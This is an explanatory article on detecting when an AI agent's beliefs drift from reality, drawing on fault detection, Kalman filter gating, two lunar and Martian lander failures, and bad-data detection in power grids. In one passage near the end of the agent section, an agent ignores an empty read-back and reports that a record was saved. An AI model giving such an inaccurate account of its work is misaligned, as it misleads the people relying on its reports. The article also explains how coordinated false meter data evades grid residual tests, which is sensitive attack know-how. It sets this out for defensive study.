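# Detecting when an AI agent's beliefs about its environment have drifted from reality

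## How engineers check a machine's picture of the world

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling a tool such as a file browser or a database, reading the result, and calling another tool until it has finished. It relies on beliefs about its surroundings, such as which files exist, what the database holds, and whether the last command worked. It can keep acting on these beliefs after they have become false. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a backup exists may delete the original, and every step leading up to the deletion will look sensible in the log.

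Engineers faced this problem before language models existed. Aircraft, chemical plants and spacecraft also act on an estimate of their own situation, and since the early 1970s control engineers have worked on detecting when that estimate no longer matches reality. This field is called fault detection. Most of its methods compare what the sensors read with what they should have read if the estimate were right.

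### State, observation and belief

The state is the set of facts about the environment that matter for the task, whether or not anyone observes them. An observation is what a sensor or tool reports about the state, and it may be incomplete, late or wrong. A belief is the agent's current estimate of the state. For a robot in an office building, the state includes the room it is in, an observation might be a set of distances to the nearest walls, and the belief includes its estimate of which room it is in.

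*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook based on a Stanford course, treats a robot's belief as a probability distribution over possible states, because the robot can never read its state directly and must estimate it from noisy, partial data. The distribution gives the robot a measure of its uncertainty as well as a best guess. A planner can use that measure to avoid risky routes or to choose an action mainly to gain information. In the textbook's account, a robot sees, thinks, acts and then sees again. Ideally, the new observations match what the robot expected under its plan, and fault detection begins when they don't.

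### Predict, compare, correct

In engineering, an observer is an estimator that runs alongside a machine and repeats two steps. In the prediction step, it uses its last estimate and the action just performed to predict the current state and the resulting sensor reading. In the correction step, it subtracts the predicted reading from the real one to get the residual, then shifts its estimate by a fraction of the residual. This fraction is called the gain.

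Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, writes the steps out for machines with many state variables. Slightly simplified, they are:

predicted state: x̂(k|k−1) = A x̂(k−1) + B u(k−1)

residual: r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k|k−1)

corrected state: x̂(k) = x̂(k|k−1) + K r(k)

Here u is the action, y the sensor reading and K the gain. A describes how the state develops on its own, B how the action changes it, and C how the state affects the readings. The best-known observer, the Kalman filter, computes its gain from the uncertainty in the prediction and in the sensor. For a single quantity that a sensor measures directly, the gain is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the prediction's and the sensor's variances. The gain therefore moves towards one as the prediction becomes less certain and towards zero as the sensor becomes less reliable. In Kalman filtering,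 the residual is called the innovation.

In simpler detectors, the designer chooses the gain. It is the only design choice in the detector that *Credible Autocoding of Fault Detection Observers* (2013) describes. If the designer chooses a gain that makes errors in the estimate shrink over time, the residual of a healthy, noise-free machine goes to zero. A fault keeps adding to the error, so the residual stays away from zero.

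Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals*, list unknown inputs, mismatches between model and machine, and faults as contributors to the residual. Because the residual combines them in one number, a large value shows that something is off, but not whether the problem is in the machine, the sensor or the engineer's equations.

Equations that predict a sensor's readings can be fairly inaccurate and still help detect a fault, as long as their errors stay about the same size while nothing is wrong. *Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (2020) describes a recording in which one sensor failed just before the 2,500-second mark. A simple Kalman filter tracked the measured quantity poorly, and its estimate often disagreed with both the failing sensor and a working duplicate, before and after the failure.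 Yet a moving average of the innovation's covariance, which measures the size of the residuals, grew significantly only after the sensor failed. This tolerance for inaccuracy matters for language-model agents because nobody has exact equations for a file system that other people are using.

### How large is too large

Real sensors are noisy, so even a machine that is working correctly produces residuals. To judge whether a residual is unusually large, an engineer divides it by the standard deviation that residuals have when nothing is wrong. The result is called the normalised residual, and a value of 3 means three standard deviations for a thermometer or an altimeter. For several sensors, the corresponding quantity is r′V⁻¹r, where r is the vector of residuals and V is their predicted covariance. Willsky uses it to measure how well a filter is tracking.

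The alarm goes off when the normalised residual passes a threshold. With bell-curve noise and a threshold of three standard deviations, about one healthy reading in 370 will cause a false alarm by chance. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed faults. *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, a survey by Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), describes the conflict as inherent: making a filter less sensitive to errors in the model usually makes it less sensitive to faults as well. Engineers also watch the detection delay, which is the time between the start of the fault and the alarm.

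The settings should be as strict as the consequences of an error require, and in civil aviation they are very strict. Lee and O'Laughlin's *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System*, a simulation study from the American research organisation MITRE, uses a limit of one false alert per 100,000 hours. The system must also detect a position error beyond its stated bound with a probability of 0.999.

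One way to use a sensitive threshold is to require the signal to stay above it for some time. Willsky notes that designers often do this, which filters out freak readings but delays detection. A test that looks at only one reading can also miss some faults. In simulations of a spacecraft working out its orientation, *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) found that a one-reading test worked well on short spikes in the sensor data. With one type of Kalman filter, it caught large spikes but missed small ones, and it did badly when a sensor dropped out intermittently. A test on a run of residuals caught those dropouts.

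### A leaking tank

A water tank shows how these quantities interact. A pump should raise the level by 5 cm every minute, and a gauge measures the level with noise of standard deviation 0.5 cm. The observer has been running for a while and correctly estimates the level at 100 cm when a leak starts draining 1 cm per minute. The observer's equations don't account for a leak.

This example uses a gain of 0.5 and leaves out noise for now. After one minute the observer predicts 105 cm and the gauge reads 104, so the residual is −1. The observer corrects its estimate by half the residual, to 104.5. A minute later it predicts 109.5 and the gauge reads 108, so the residual is −1.5. After another minute the residual is −1.75. The residuals approach −2 because at that point each correction is 1 cm, which exactly offsets what the leak removes in a minute.

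The gauge's noise enters each residual twice, directly through the new reading and indirectly through the old readings that shaped the estimate. With a gain of 0.5, the residual's standard deviation is about 0.58 cm, which puts a three-sigma threshold at 1.73 cm. Without noise, the residual barely crosses this threshold at minute three. In a real tank, chance would move the alarm a little earlier or later, but once the residual has settled near −2 cm, each new reading has about a two in three chance of triggering it.

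With a gain of 1, the observer discards its prediction every minute and adopts the gauge reading as its new estimate. After the first minute, its estimate is 104 cm. It then predicts 109 cm, the gauge reads 108 cm, and the residual is −1 cm. Without noise, the residual stays at −1 cm for as long as the leak lasts. That is less than half the threshold, which has risen to 2.12 cm because every residual now includes the noise of two full readings. Noise will push the residual past the threshold in about one reading in eighteen, but an operator could easily attribute these isolated alarms to the gauge.

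| Gain | Standard deviation of residual (cm) | Three-sigma threshold (cm) | Noise-free residual, minutes 1 to 3 (cm) | Long-run residual (cm) | Threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.54 | −1, −1.9, −2.71 | −10 | minute 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.73 | −1, −1.5, −1.75 | −2 | minute 3 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.12 | −1, −1, −1 | −1 | never |

An estimator that follows its sensor too readily hides the fault, even when its estimates are more accurate. During the leak, the observer with gain 1 estimates the water level better than the observer with gain 0.5. Its error is only the gauge's noise, while the other observer's estimate ends up 1 cm too high. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) argues more generally that the Kalman filter's attractive statistical properties do not guarantee the best fault detector, as measured by detection rate, false alarm rate and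 mean time to detection.

A very low gain can make the alarm ring over a small error in the model, even though it looks good in the table. In the long run, the residual equals the unmodelled loss divided by the gain. Suppose there is no leak, but the pump delivers 0.2 cm per minute less than its rated amount. The residual settles at a harmless −0.4 cm with a gain of 0.5, but at −2 cm with a gain of 0.1, which makes the alarm ring most of the time.

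Lee and O'Laughlin simulated an aircraft navigation system that combines satellite positioning with inertial sensors in a Kalman filter. Such a filter tends to absorb a slow drift in its measurements as though the aircraft were really moving that way. They made the distance signal from one satellite drift at different speeds while few other satellites were in view. The system raised an alarm within about 5 minutes for a drift of 2 m/s, after about 10 minutes for 0.5 m/s, and after about 25 minutes for 0.1 m/s. With drifts of 0.2 m/s or less, the residual from any one processing cycle hardly rose above its normal scatter. In one of the two methods they tested, only averages over 10 and 30 minutes revealed the slowest drift. The simulations left out random measurement noise, so they show how the filter adapts but don't reliably show how often it would miss a drift in service.

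### Detection and isolation

The tank's alarm would go off in the same way whether the tank was leaking or its gauge was drifting downwards by 1 cm per minute, because the readings would be identical. The alarm therefore detects a fault but does not isolate it, which means working out which part is at fault. Sheikhi and colleagues add two later tasks, estimating the size of the fault and limiting its consequences.

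Faults can occur in the sensors, in the actuators (the valves, pumps and motors that carry out commands) or in the equipment itself. Venkateswaran and Kravaris (2025) use this division in *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* and count a leaking tank as an equipment fault. They explain that an engineer can tell faults apart by building a bank of residual generators, one for each fault, and designing each so that it does not respond to the other faults. The pattern of alarms then shows which fault has occurred. The navigation system in the MITRE study works on a related principle. It runs one filter on all the satellites and further filters that each leave out one satellite. When the full filter raises an alarm, the system compares the others to find the faulty satellite and continues without it. It identified the right satellite in every case that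 Lee and O'Laughlin examined.

### Redundancy, parity relations and observability

A tank with a single gauge has no redundancy, meaning no second way to know the same fact. Physical redundancy means adding a second device. If both gauges read lower than predicted, water is probably escaping, and if only one does, that gauge is probably drifting. Analytical redundancy replaces the second device with a known relation between quantities, such as the one between the pump's rate and the rise in level. Sheikhi and colleagues report that safety-critical applications commonly call for physical redundancy. Their survey covers analytical redundancy, where the simplest residual is the real output minus the output of a mathematical model.

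A parity relation is an equation between readings and actions that holds only when nothing is faulty. For the tank, the current reading minus the reading a minute ago, minus 5 cm, should be zero, give or take the noise. This expression is the same as the residual of the observer with gain 1, which follows from a classical result, cited by Sheikhi and colleagues, that a parity relation amounts to a "deadbeat" observer, one that eliminates the effect of its old errors as fast as possible. The parity relation therefore has the weakness shown in the third row of the table. A longer window helps, because if the check compares the current reading with the one three minutes earlier, the leak contributes −3 cm while the threshold stays at 2.12.

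A set of sensors can support only a limited number of these checks. For a system with n state variables and m sensors, each read s times, Li and colleagues give the maximum number of independent parity relations as sm − n. Estimating the unknown state takes n of the readings, and only the rest can be used for checks. For example, one reading of a gauge gives an estimate of the level but no check, and a second reading allows one check.

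A system's state is observable if it can be worked out from the available observations. If a meter on the inlet pipe replaced the gauge, the tank's level would become unobservable, because a tank that started at 20 cm would always produce the same readings as one that started at 90 cm. Parity relations are tied to observability because engineers derive them from the matrix that describes how the state affects successive readings. Sheikhi and colleagues use a corresponding property for faults, called detectability. They collect all the combinations of actions and readings that a healthy system could produce, and count a fault as detectable if it always leads outside that set. A fault that stays inside the set produces no residual, so lowering the threshold can't reveal it.

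Whether a fault shows also depends on what the machine has been doing. According to *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026), how strongly a change in a system's parameters appears in the innovation depends on past inputs. In the tank, a jammed inlet valve doesn't show while the pump is off. Engineers sometimes choose an action to expose a fault, which they call active diagnosis. An agent can do something similar by looking again at what it has just changed.

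### The scheme applied to a language-model agent

Every agent runs inside an ordinary program called the runtime. In each round, the runtime sends the model the task, a description of the tools and a log of everything so far. The model replies with text, which may include a tool call. The runtime executes the call, adds the result to the log and starts the next round. In engineering terms, the tool call is the action, its result is the observation, and the files, tables and web pages behind the tools make up the state.

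The usual formal model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and two tables of probabilities. T(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a turns state s into state s′, and O(o|s′,a) is the chance of then observing o. The decision-maker never sees s. The best it can do is keep a belief b(s), a probability for each possible state, and update it in two steps:

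predict: b⁻(s′) = Σ T(s′|s,a) b(s), summed over all s

correct: b(s′) is proportional to O(o|s′,a) × b⁻(s′)

Gammelli and colleagues derive the Bayes filter for robots. The Kalman filter is the special case for linear systems with bell-curve noise.

Suppose an agent asks a tool to save a customer record. Such writes take effect 95% of the time, and a failed write still returns "ok" 80% of the time. The probability of failure is 5% before the reply and 4% after an "ok". The reply provides almost no evidence because it was likely whether or not the write succeeded. The agent then does a read-back, querying the database to confirm that the record was saved, and finds it missing. If a failed write always leaves the record missing, and a successful one is briefly invisible 2% of the time, the probability of failure rises to 68%. Given the agent's belief before the query, a missing record had a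 probability of only about 6%. That low probability substitutes for a large residual, since an expected database reply can't be subtracted from a real one the way water levels can.

All of this requires access to the agent's belief, b(s). In a Kalman filter, the estimate is a variable in a program, so an engineer can print it. A language model has no such variable. It works from the whole history again in each round, and no memory cell holds an entry such as "record saved: 96%". Engineers must therefore work out what the agent believes before they can compare that belief with the facts.

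Engineers can most easily learn what an agent believes from what it writes in its reasoning, its reports or its answers to direct questions. But a stated belief may not be the one that guides the next action, and a question asked mid-task stays in the agent's context and may change what it does afterwards. Engineers can also infer beliefs from the agent's actions, which the runtime logs anyway. An agent that sends a welcome e-mail to a new customer, for example, is acting as if the customer's record was saved, whatever it writes. But an action reveals only beliefs about the facts it depends on, often only when the mistake does its damage. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a given fact from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. This requires access to the model's internals and examples with known answers,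 and the model does not necessarily use a fact that a probe can recover.

The engineer cannot set the gain either. A model that treats every tool result as correct behaves like the observer with gain 1, and one that keeps to its plan despite contrary evidence behaves as if its gain were close to zero. The same model may do both within one task.

The missing record can have several causes. The observation may be wrong because the query went to the wrong database and returned an empty answer. This is a quiet failure, a well-formed but wrong result with no error message, and it corresponds to a faulty gauge. The action may have failed silently, as when a valve receives the command to open but stays shut. Or the world may have changed because a colleague deleted the record a minute after the agent saved it. The agent then works from stale state, information that was true when it was read but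 no longer is, like the observer whose equations contain no leak. Each cause has a different remedy (correct the query, repeat the write, or ask the colleague), so an agent that notices the surprise still has to isolate the cause.

The remaining cause, which has no counterpart among the faults of tanks and valves, is that the agent receives correct evidence on time but doesn't use it. The empty query result is in the record, yet in the next round the agent reports that it has saved the customer's details. An observer cannot fail in this way because its correction step is arithmetic that runs on every reading, whereas a language model may not make the correction at all. Another read-back may then achieve little, since the record already contains the answer. Something outside the model has to compare the agent's report with the record.

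## Two spacecraft that believed they had landed

A basic observer corrects its estimate after every reading. Spacecraft designers often add rules for readings that disagree strongly with the estimate, because a broken sensor could otherwise make the vehicle crash. In two landing attempts, Schiaparelli's on Mars in 2016 and HAKUTO-R's on the Moon in 2023, such rules caused the lander to keep using a wrong estimate. Both landers had a working altimeter but computed that they had reached the ground while still kilometres above it.

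### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars. The lander's gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, and its computer added up these rates to track its orientation. A sun sensor supplied the starting value before the lander entered the atmosphere. After that, the computer relied on the running total.

On 19 October 2016 the parachute opened normally at an altitude of 12 km, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), and the lander began to swing beneath it. Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018) found in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* that one gyroscope then exceeded its limit of about 187.5 degrees per second and stayed saturated for one second. According to the inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the guidance software calculated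 the lander's attitude as if it were turning steadily at the limit for as long as the sensor unit signalled saturation. The lander was actually swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second. When the signal ended, the computed attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software's estimate had the lander almost upside down.

The engineers had expected the saturation signal to last 15 milliseconds. A steady turn at the limit adds less than 3 degrees in that time, and Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded if the signal had been that short. After the unit was delivered, nobody had tested how it behaved in saturation.

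For almost a minute the wrong attitude did no harm. Then the radar altimeter came on and began to measure the distance to the ground along its beams. To turn a distance into an altitude, the computer needed the attitude:

altitude = measured distance × cos(angle between the beam and the vertical)

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km would become an altitude of roughly −3.6 km.

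The software detected a mismatch between the radar's data and the estimate from the inertial sensors. The check failed for more than five seconds, and then a time-out forced the radar data into the calculation anyway, because the designers had reasoned that the lander could not land without radar. The software combined the radar's correct distances with the unchanged attitude estimate.

Once the computer estimated that the lander was below ground level, it ran every later landing step immediately. The lander dropped its parachute and back shell, which Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* says it should have kept until it was between 1.2 and 0.6 km up. It then fired its thrusters, which were set to shut down when the lander's combined energy of height and motion fell below a set value. At the estimated altitude of −3.6 km,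 the lander would have had to be falling at more than 160 metres per second to cancel the negative height term. The thrusters stopped after 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, and the computer switched on the systems meant for use on the surface. The lander fell freely from about 3.7 km and hit the ground about 34 seconds later at about 150 metres per second.

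### Checking the belief itself

The simplest check that would have caught the error is a test for negative altitude. The computer needed the altitude for its failed comparison, so it had the negative value for at least eight seconds before it released the parachute. Tolker-Nielsen notes that no software on board tested whether the altitude was plausible.

This check would also have isolated the fault. A measured distance is positive even if the radar is faulty, so the formula above can give a negative altitude only if the angle is greater than 90 degrees. The negative altitude therefore pointed to the attitude, not the radar, as the source of the error.

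The inquiry recommended several such limits on the state a lander's computer can accept. One checks the lander's attitude. The radar pointed down through the lander's base and would have received no echoes from the ground if the lander had been upside down, so the first echo contradicted the computer's estimate that it was. Another checks for sudden changes, since a lander can't go from 3.7 km to below the surface in one second. A third compares the descent with the preflight timetable. Schiaparelli should have touched down at 14:48:05, but its computer estimated that it was below ground 79 seconds before then.

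None of these limits requires another sensor. According to Tolker-Nielsen, they are missing because the designers treated the attitude estimate as perfect and considered only radar faults. Money was short throughout the project, so ESA gave up duplicate electronics, and pressure to meet the 2016 launch date encouraged shortcuts in fault handling.

A limit is of little use, though, if the software has no other way to continue. Schiaparelli could not abort its descent, and its designers had defined no recovery procedure. The inquiry board believed the lander might still have been able to land with the equipment on board, because the software could have used the radar to work out the lander's tilt. The designers would have had to develop and test a backup guidance mode for this before launch.

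### HAKUTO-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. ispace (2023) reports that the descent began about 100 km above the surface and went as expected for most of the following hour. The altitude computed from the inertial sensors had come to agree with the readings of a laser rangefinder, which measures the distance to the ground. The lander then crossed a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater. The ground dropped away, and the rangefinder correctly showed a sharp rise in altitude.

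The software had a filter that rejected altitude readings far from the lander's own estimate. It classified the jump as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on. The lander completed its braking as planned and slowed to less than 1 metre per second, upright, with a computed altitude of zero, but it was still about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, then fell, hitting the surface at more than 100 metres per second, according to SpaceNews. The final altitude error was larger than the height of the rim, perhaps because an uncorrected estimate also accumulates errors of its own.

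ispace's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, told SpaceNews that the filter was a deliberate choice "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure." The original landing site was a plain with few craters, where a sudden jump of 3 km would indeed have suggested a broken rangefinder. The company moved the site into Atlas crater after the critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The filter's assumption about the world had gone out of date before launch.

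The limits that would have saved Schiaparelli would not have helped here, because zero is a possible altitude and the estimate reached it smoothly at about the scheduled landing time. Such limits catch only impossible beliefs. If an agent reports processing 1,200 rows of a 1,000-row table, a simple runtime rule can catch the error, but the same rule would pass a report of 1,000 rows from an agent that had stopped at 600.

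### How a gate locks in a wrong estimate

A gate is a rule that discards readings far from the prediction. Like an alarm, it compares the normalised residual with a threshold. The residual is normalised by dividing it by a standard deviation that combines the uncertainty of the estimate with the noise of the sensor. If the result is below the threshold, the filter corrects its estimate as usual. Otherwise it discards the reading and keeps the prediction as its new estimate.

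Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in the NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, call gates essential for the extended Kalman filter, the version engineers use when the equations are not linear. That filter relies on approximations that break down when a residual is large. Cantone and Chirkis (2019), in the US Navy report *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters*, explain that a gate at five or more standard deviations will stop most readings from a failed instrument while letting through unusual but genuine ones. They warn that the gate may also reject good readings when a vehicle manoeuvres sharply.

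In a simple example, a lander descends 100 m between readings, and its altitude estimate starts out correct at 2,000 m. The gate rejects any reading more than 120 m from the prediction, and the gain for accepted readings is 0.75. Just before the second reading, the lander crosses a cliff and the ground below it drops by 300 m. The altimeter works perfectly, and the example ignores noise.

| Reading | True altitude and altimeter reading (m) | Prediction with gate (m) | Residual with gate (m) | Gate's decision | Prediction without gate (m) | Residual without gate (m) |
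|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 0 | accept | 1,900 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 300 | refuse | 1,800 | 300 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 300 | refuse | 1,925 | 75 |
| 4 | 1,900 | 1,600 | 300 | refuse | 1,881 | 19 |
| 20 | 300 | 0 | 300 | refuse | 300 | 0 |

Without the gate, the observer recovers almost completely within three readings. When the gate is used, the first rejected reading leaves the estimate 300 m too low. The next prediction starts from that estimate, so it is also 300 m too low, and the gate rejects the next reading for the same reason. Nothing in the loop can reduce the error, and at the twentieth reading the computer calculates that the lander is on the ground when it is still 300 m up.

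ispace does not say whether its software tested each later reading or shut the rangefinder out for good after the first. The result would have been the same as long as the gap stayed large. Cantone and Chirkis describe this general failure, in which a filter rejects all its measurements and continues uncorrected. They trace it to a gate that is too strict or to too much confidence in the model, and add that an unmodelled force can bring it on gradually by pulling the vehicle away from its predicted path.

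### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to widen the gate as the estimate becomes less certain. A Kalman filter does this by itself if its designers have allowed for enough error in the model. Suppose they assume standard deviations of 30 m for the error added by each prediction and 20 m for the altimeter's noise. During normal operation, a three-sigma gate then settles at 120 m and the gain at 0.75, as in the table. Each time the filter rejects a reading, its uncertainty grows and the gate widens, first to 150 m and then to 175 m. The gate continues to widen with each rejection and reaches 309 m at the eleventh reading after the cliff edge. The filter accepts that reading, which leaves an error of 11 m.

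By then the lander has descended another kilometre. A broken altimeter that always read 300 m too high would also pass the gate at that point, and the filter would give its reading a weight of 96%, because the filter's own estimate has become so uncertain. If the designers had instead assumed an error of 1 m per prediction, the gate would have opened far enough only after more than 9,500 rejected readings.

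Operators can also widen or override the gate by hand. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend a command that resets the filter's uncertainty without changing its estimate, for cases where the filter has become overconfident but the estimate still seems sound. They also recommend a three-way switch for each type of measurement, where "accept" leaves the decision to the gate, "inhibit" rejects the measurement regardless, and "force" admits it regardless. Both tools require an operator who knows whether the filter or the measurement is right and has time to send the command.

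Another approach is to keep the rejected readings and compare them with each other. In the table they are 2,100, 2,000 and 1,900 m, the same steady descent that the model predicts but 300 m higher. A sensor producing random values would be very unlikely to show this pattern, so the software could readmit the altimeter after three or four such readings instead of eleven. Such a rule would probably have readmitted HAKUTO-R's rangefinder, which kept measuring the altitude accurately after the crater rim. However, it would readmit a sensor with a constant offset just as quickly, because that sensor's readings are also consistent with each other.

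The software can also check a third source. Carpenter and D'Souza suggest comparing the filter's estimate of a spacecraft's orbit with a backup estimate or, if the spacecraft has satellite navigation, with the position that the receiver calculates on its own. HAKUTO-R could have used a map of the ground below its route, since its software could have predicted the jump from a map showing the cliff. A third source costs money and has to be independent of the other two. If a backup is copied from the filter after an error has crept in, it will contain the same error and seem to confirm it. Engineers can add enough meters to an electricity network to identify a faulty one, but a small lander has little room for extra sensors.

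### Sensor fault or belief fault

Schiaparelli's software used data from a sensor it had flagged as suspect, while HAKUTO-R's software excluded such data. The designers of both wrongly decided in advance that a large disagreement between sensor and estimate would mean a faulty sensor. As with the leaking tank and its gauge, the residual alone could not show which of the two was wrong. To decide, the software needs further evidence or an assumption about which fault is more common. In Bayesian terms, both designs gave a wrong estimate a prior probability of zero, so no amount of evidence could have raised it.

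Always trusting the sensor would also be a mistake. ispace's second lander, Resilience, tried to land on 6 June 2025. Valid readings from its laser rangefinder arrived late, the lander could not slow down enough, and it most likely hit the surface hard. ispace (2025) traced the failure to the rangefinder's hardware and ruled out the guidance software. It concluded that the instrument had most likely deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. The company spent 18 days analysing the flight data, which included checking that the rangefinder had been pointing the right way. It expects new landing sensors and more testing to add up to 1.5 billion yen to the cost of its next two missions.

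A language-model agent faces the same ambiguity when it searches for a file it has just saved and finds nothing. If the model dismisses the result as a glitch, as language models sometimes do with evidence against a prior belief, it is in effect applying a gate whose threshold nobody has set. An agent usually has more time to check than a lander does, so the runtime can delay the next action while it repeats the search and lists the folder with a different tool.

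## Power grids and the errors that cross-checking cannot see

Unlike the two lost landers, a power grid has many more instruments than its operators need to work out its state. The control centre combines all the readings from one moment into a single estimate, then checks how well each reading fits. Engineers call this static state estimation because, as *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) explains, it uses only the latest readings and no information about earlier states. It therefore compares each reading with the other meters' readings, not with a prediction based on earlier states. This can identify one broken meter among many good ones, but it can fail when several meters have errors that are consistent with one another.

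### Estimating the state from surplus meters

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, set out the usual linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables, and e is the list of meter errors. Each row of the matrix H gives one meter's error-free reading for a given state. The state variables are usually the voltage angles at the substations, which determine how much power flows along each line.

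The least-squares estimate x̂ is the state whose predicted readings, Hx̂, come closest to the real ones. The estimator squares each difference and divides it by the meter's variance, so precise meters count for more, and it minimises the sum. The solution is:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a diagonal matrix with entries equal to one divided by each meter's variance. The residuals are the remaining differences, r = z − Hx̂.

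Suppose three lines connect substations A, B and C in a triangle. The state variables x1 and x2 are the voltage angles at A and B relative to C, scaled so that a difference of one unit sends 1 megawatt along a line. Meter 1 measures the flow from A to C, which is x1. Meter 2 measures the flow from B to C, which is x2. Meter 3 measures the total flow into C, which is x1 + x2.

The true values are x1 = 20 and x2 = 10, but meter 3 reads 3 too high, so the readings are 20, 10 and 33. No state fits all three. Least squares estimates x1 = 21 and x2 = 11, which predicts readings of 21, 11 and 32. The residuals are −1, −1 and +1, so the discrepancy is spread across all three meters. The sum of squares is 3, compared with 9 if the estimate had matched meters 1 and 2 exactly and left the whole discrepancy on meter 3.

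### Finding the bad meter

The control centre tests whether the residuals are too large as a group by dividing each one by its meter's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. If the meter errors follow a bell curve, this sum has a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, one for each surplus reading. With noise of 0.5 megawatts per meter, the sum in the example is 12. Healthy meters would produce a sum above 6.63 only 1% of the time, so the alarm goes off.

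The alarm doesn't identify which meter is wrong. If meter 1 or meter 2 had read 3 too low, the residuals would also have been −1, −1 and +1. With three meters and two unknowns, there is only one check, which is whether the total matches the sum of its parts.

A fourth meter on the line from A to B, which measures x1 − x2, adds a second check. Engineers then use the largest-normalised-residual test to find the faulty meter, dividing each residual by its standard deviation. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) gives the covariance of the residuals as R − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹Hᵀ, where R holds the meters' variances. *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010) notes that each normalised residual follows a standard bell curve when there is no bad data. A common threshold for flagging bad data is 3.

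| Error (megawatts) | Residuals of meters 1 to 4 | Normalised residuals of meters 1 to 4 | Meter the test picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 in meter 1 | 2, 0, −1, −1 | 4.9, 0, −3.5, −3.5 | 1 |
| +3 in meter 2 | 0, 2, −1, 1 | 0, 4.9, −3.5, 3.5 | 2 |
| +3 in meter 3 | −1, −1, 1, 0 | −2.4, −2.4, 3.5, 0 | 3 |
| +3 in meter 4 | −1, 1, 0, 1 | −2.4, 2.4, 0, 3.5 | 4 |
| +4 in meters 1 and 3 | 1.3, −1.3, 0, −1.3 | 3.3, −3.3, 0, −4.6 | 4 |

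The third row shows why the division matters. An error in meter 3 leaves three residuals of equal size, but the estimate follows meter 3 more closely than meters 1 and 2, so meter 3's residuals are normally smaller and a residual of 1 is more unusual for it. The control centre removes the meter identified by the test and estimates the state again, and repeats this until no residual exceeds the threshold.

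A fourth meter that duplicated meter 1 would have been less useful. The grid would still have two checks, but an error of +3 in meter 3 would leave the same residuals (−0.6, −1.2, 1.2 and −0.6) as an error of −3 in meter 2. The duplicate would help confirm meter 1, but meters 2 and 3 would still appear together in the only check that involves either of them.

### Errors that leave no residual

Suppose the grid again has only the first three meters, and meters 1 and 3 both read 2 too high. The readings are 22, 10 and 32. Since 22 + 10 = 32, every residual is zero, even though the estimate of x1 is 2 too high. A grid with accurate meters and x1 = 22 would have produced the same readings.

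Liu and colleagues proved the general result, first published in 2009. If the errors e equal the change in readings that a real change of state c would cause (e = Hc), the estimate shifts by c and the predicted readings shift by Hc. The residuals don't change, so no test on them can reveal the errors.

Independent meter faults would rarely produce such errors. Liu and colleagues studied deliberate tampering, and they confirmed in simulations of standard test grids that false readings could pass the tests. They also stress that an attacker would need access to the meters and knowledge of the grid's current configuration, which changes often and which power companies guard. Experienced operators might still notice a problem. The proof also assumes a linear model, which is less accurate for large grids.

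Engineers can prevent errors of this kind from staying hidden by protecting enough meters to determine the whole state by themselves. Any false change of state would then have to show up in at least one protected reading. They can also add a meter whose reading would change if the false state were real. In the example, either the meter on the line from A to B or a duplicate of meter 1 would work, as long as it doesn't share the fault.

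But the extra meter must be given enough weight. Even with the meter between A and B, errors of 2 in meters 1 and 3 stay below both alarm thresholds. Errors of 4 raise the alarm, but the test then identifies meter 4 as the faulty one (last row of the table), although it provides the only evidence that x1 is wrong. Once the control centre removes it, the readings from the other three meters are perfectly consistent with a false state. A protected meter should therefore be exempt from removal.

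### Two stuck sensors against one working sensor

Voting among sensors that measure the same quantity is the simplest case of this method. If three sensors read 4, 4 and 16 degrees, the least-squares estimate is their mean, 8, and the residuals are −4, −4 and +8. The test flags the third sensor as faulty because it has the largest residual, even if it is the only one working.

The case for voting depends on the sensors failing independently. If each of three sensors is independently wrong on one flight in 100, two or more will be wrong together on only about three flights in 10,000. But if a single cause disables two of them on one flight in 1,000, the vote will fail at least that often, however reliable the sensors are otherwise. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Adding more sensors doesn't help if the same cause disables most of them.

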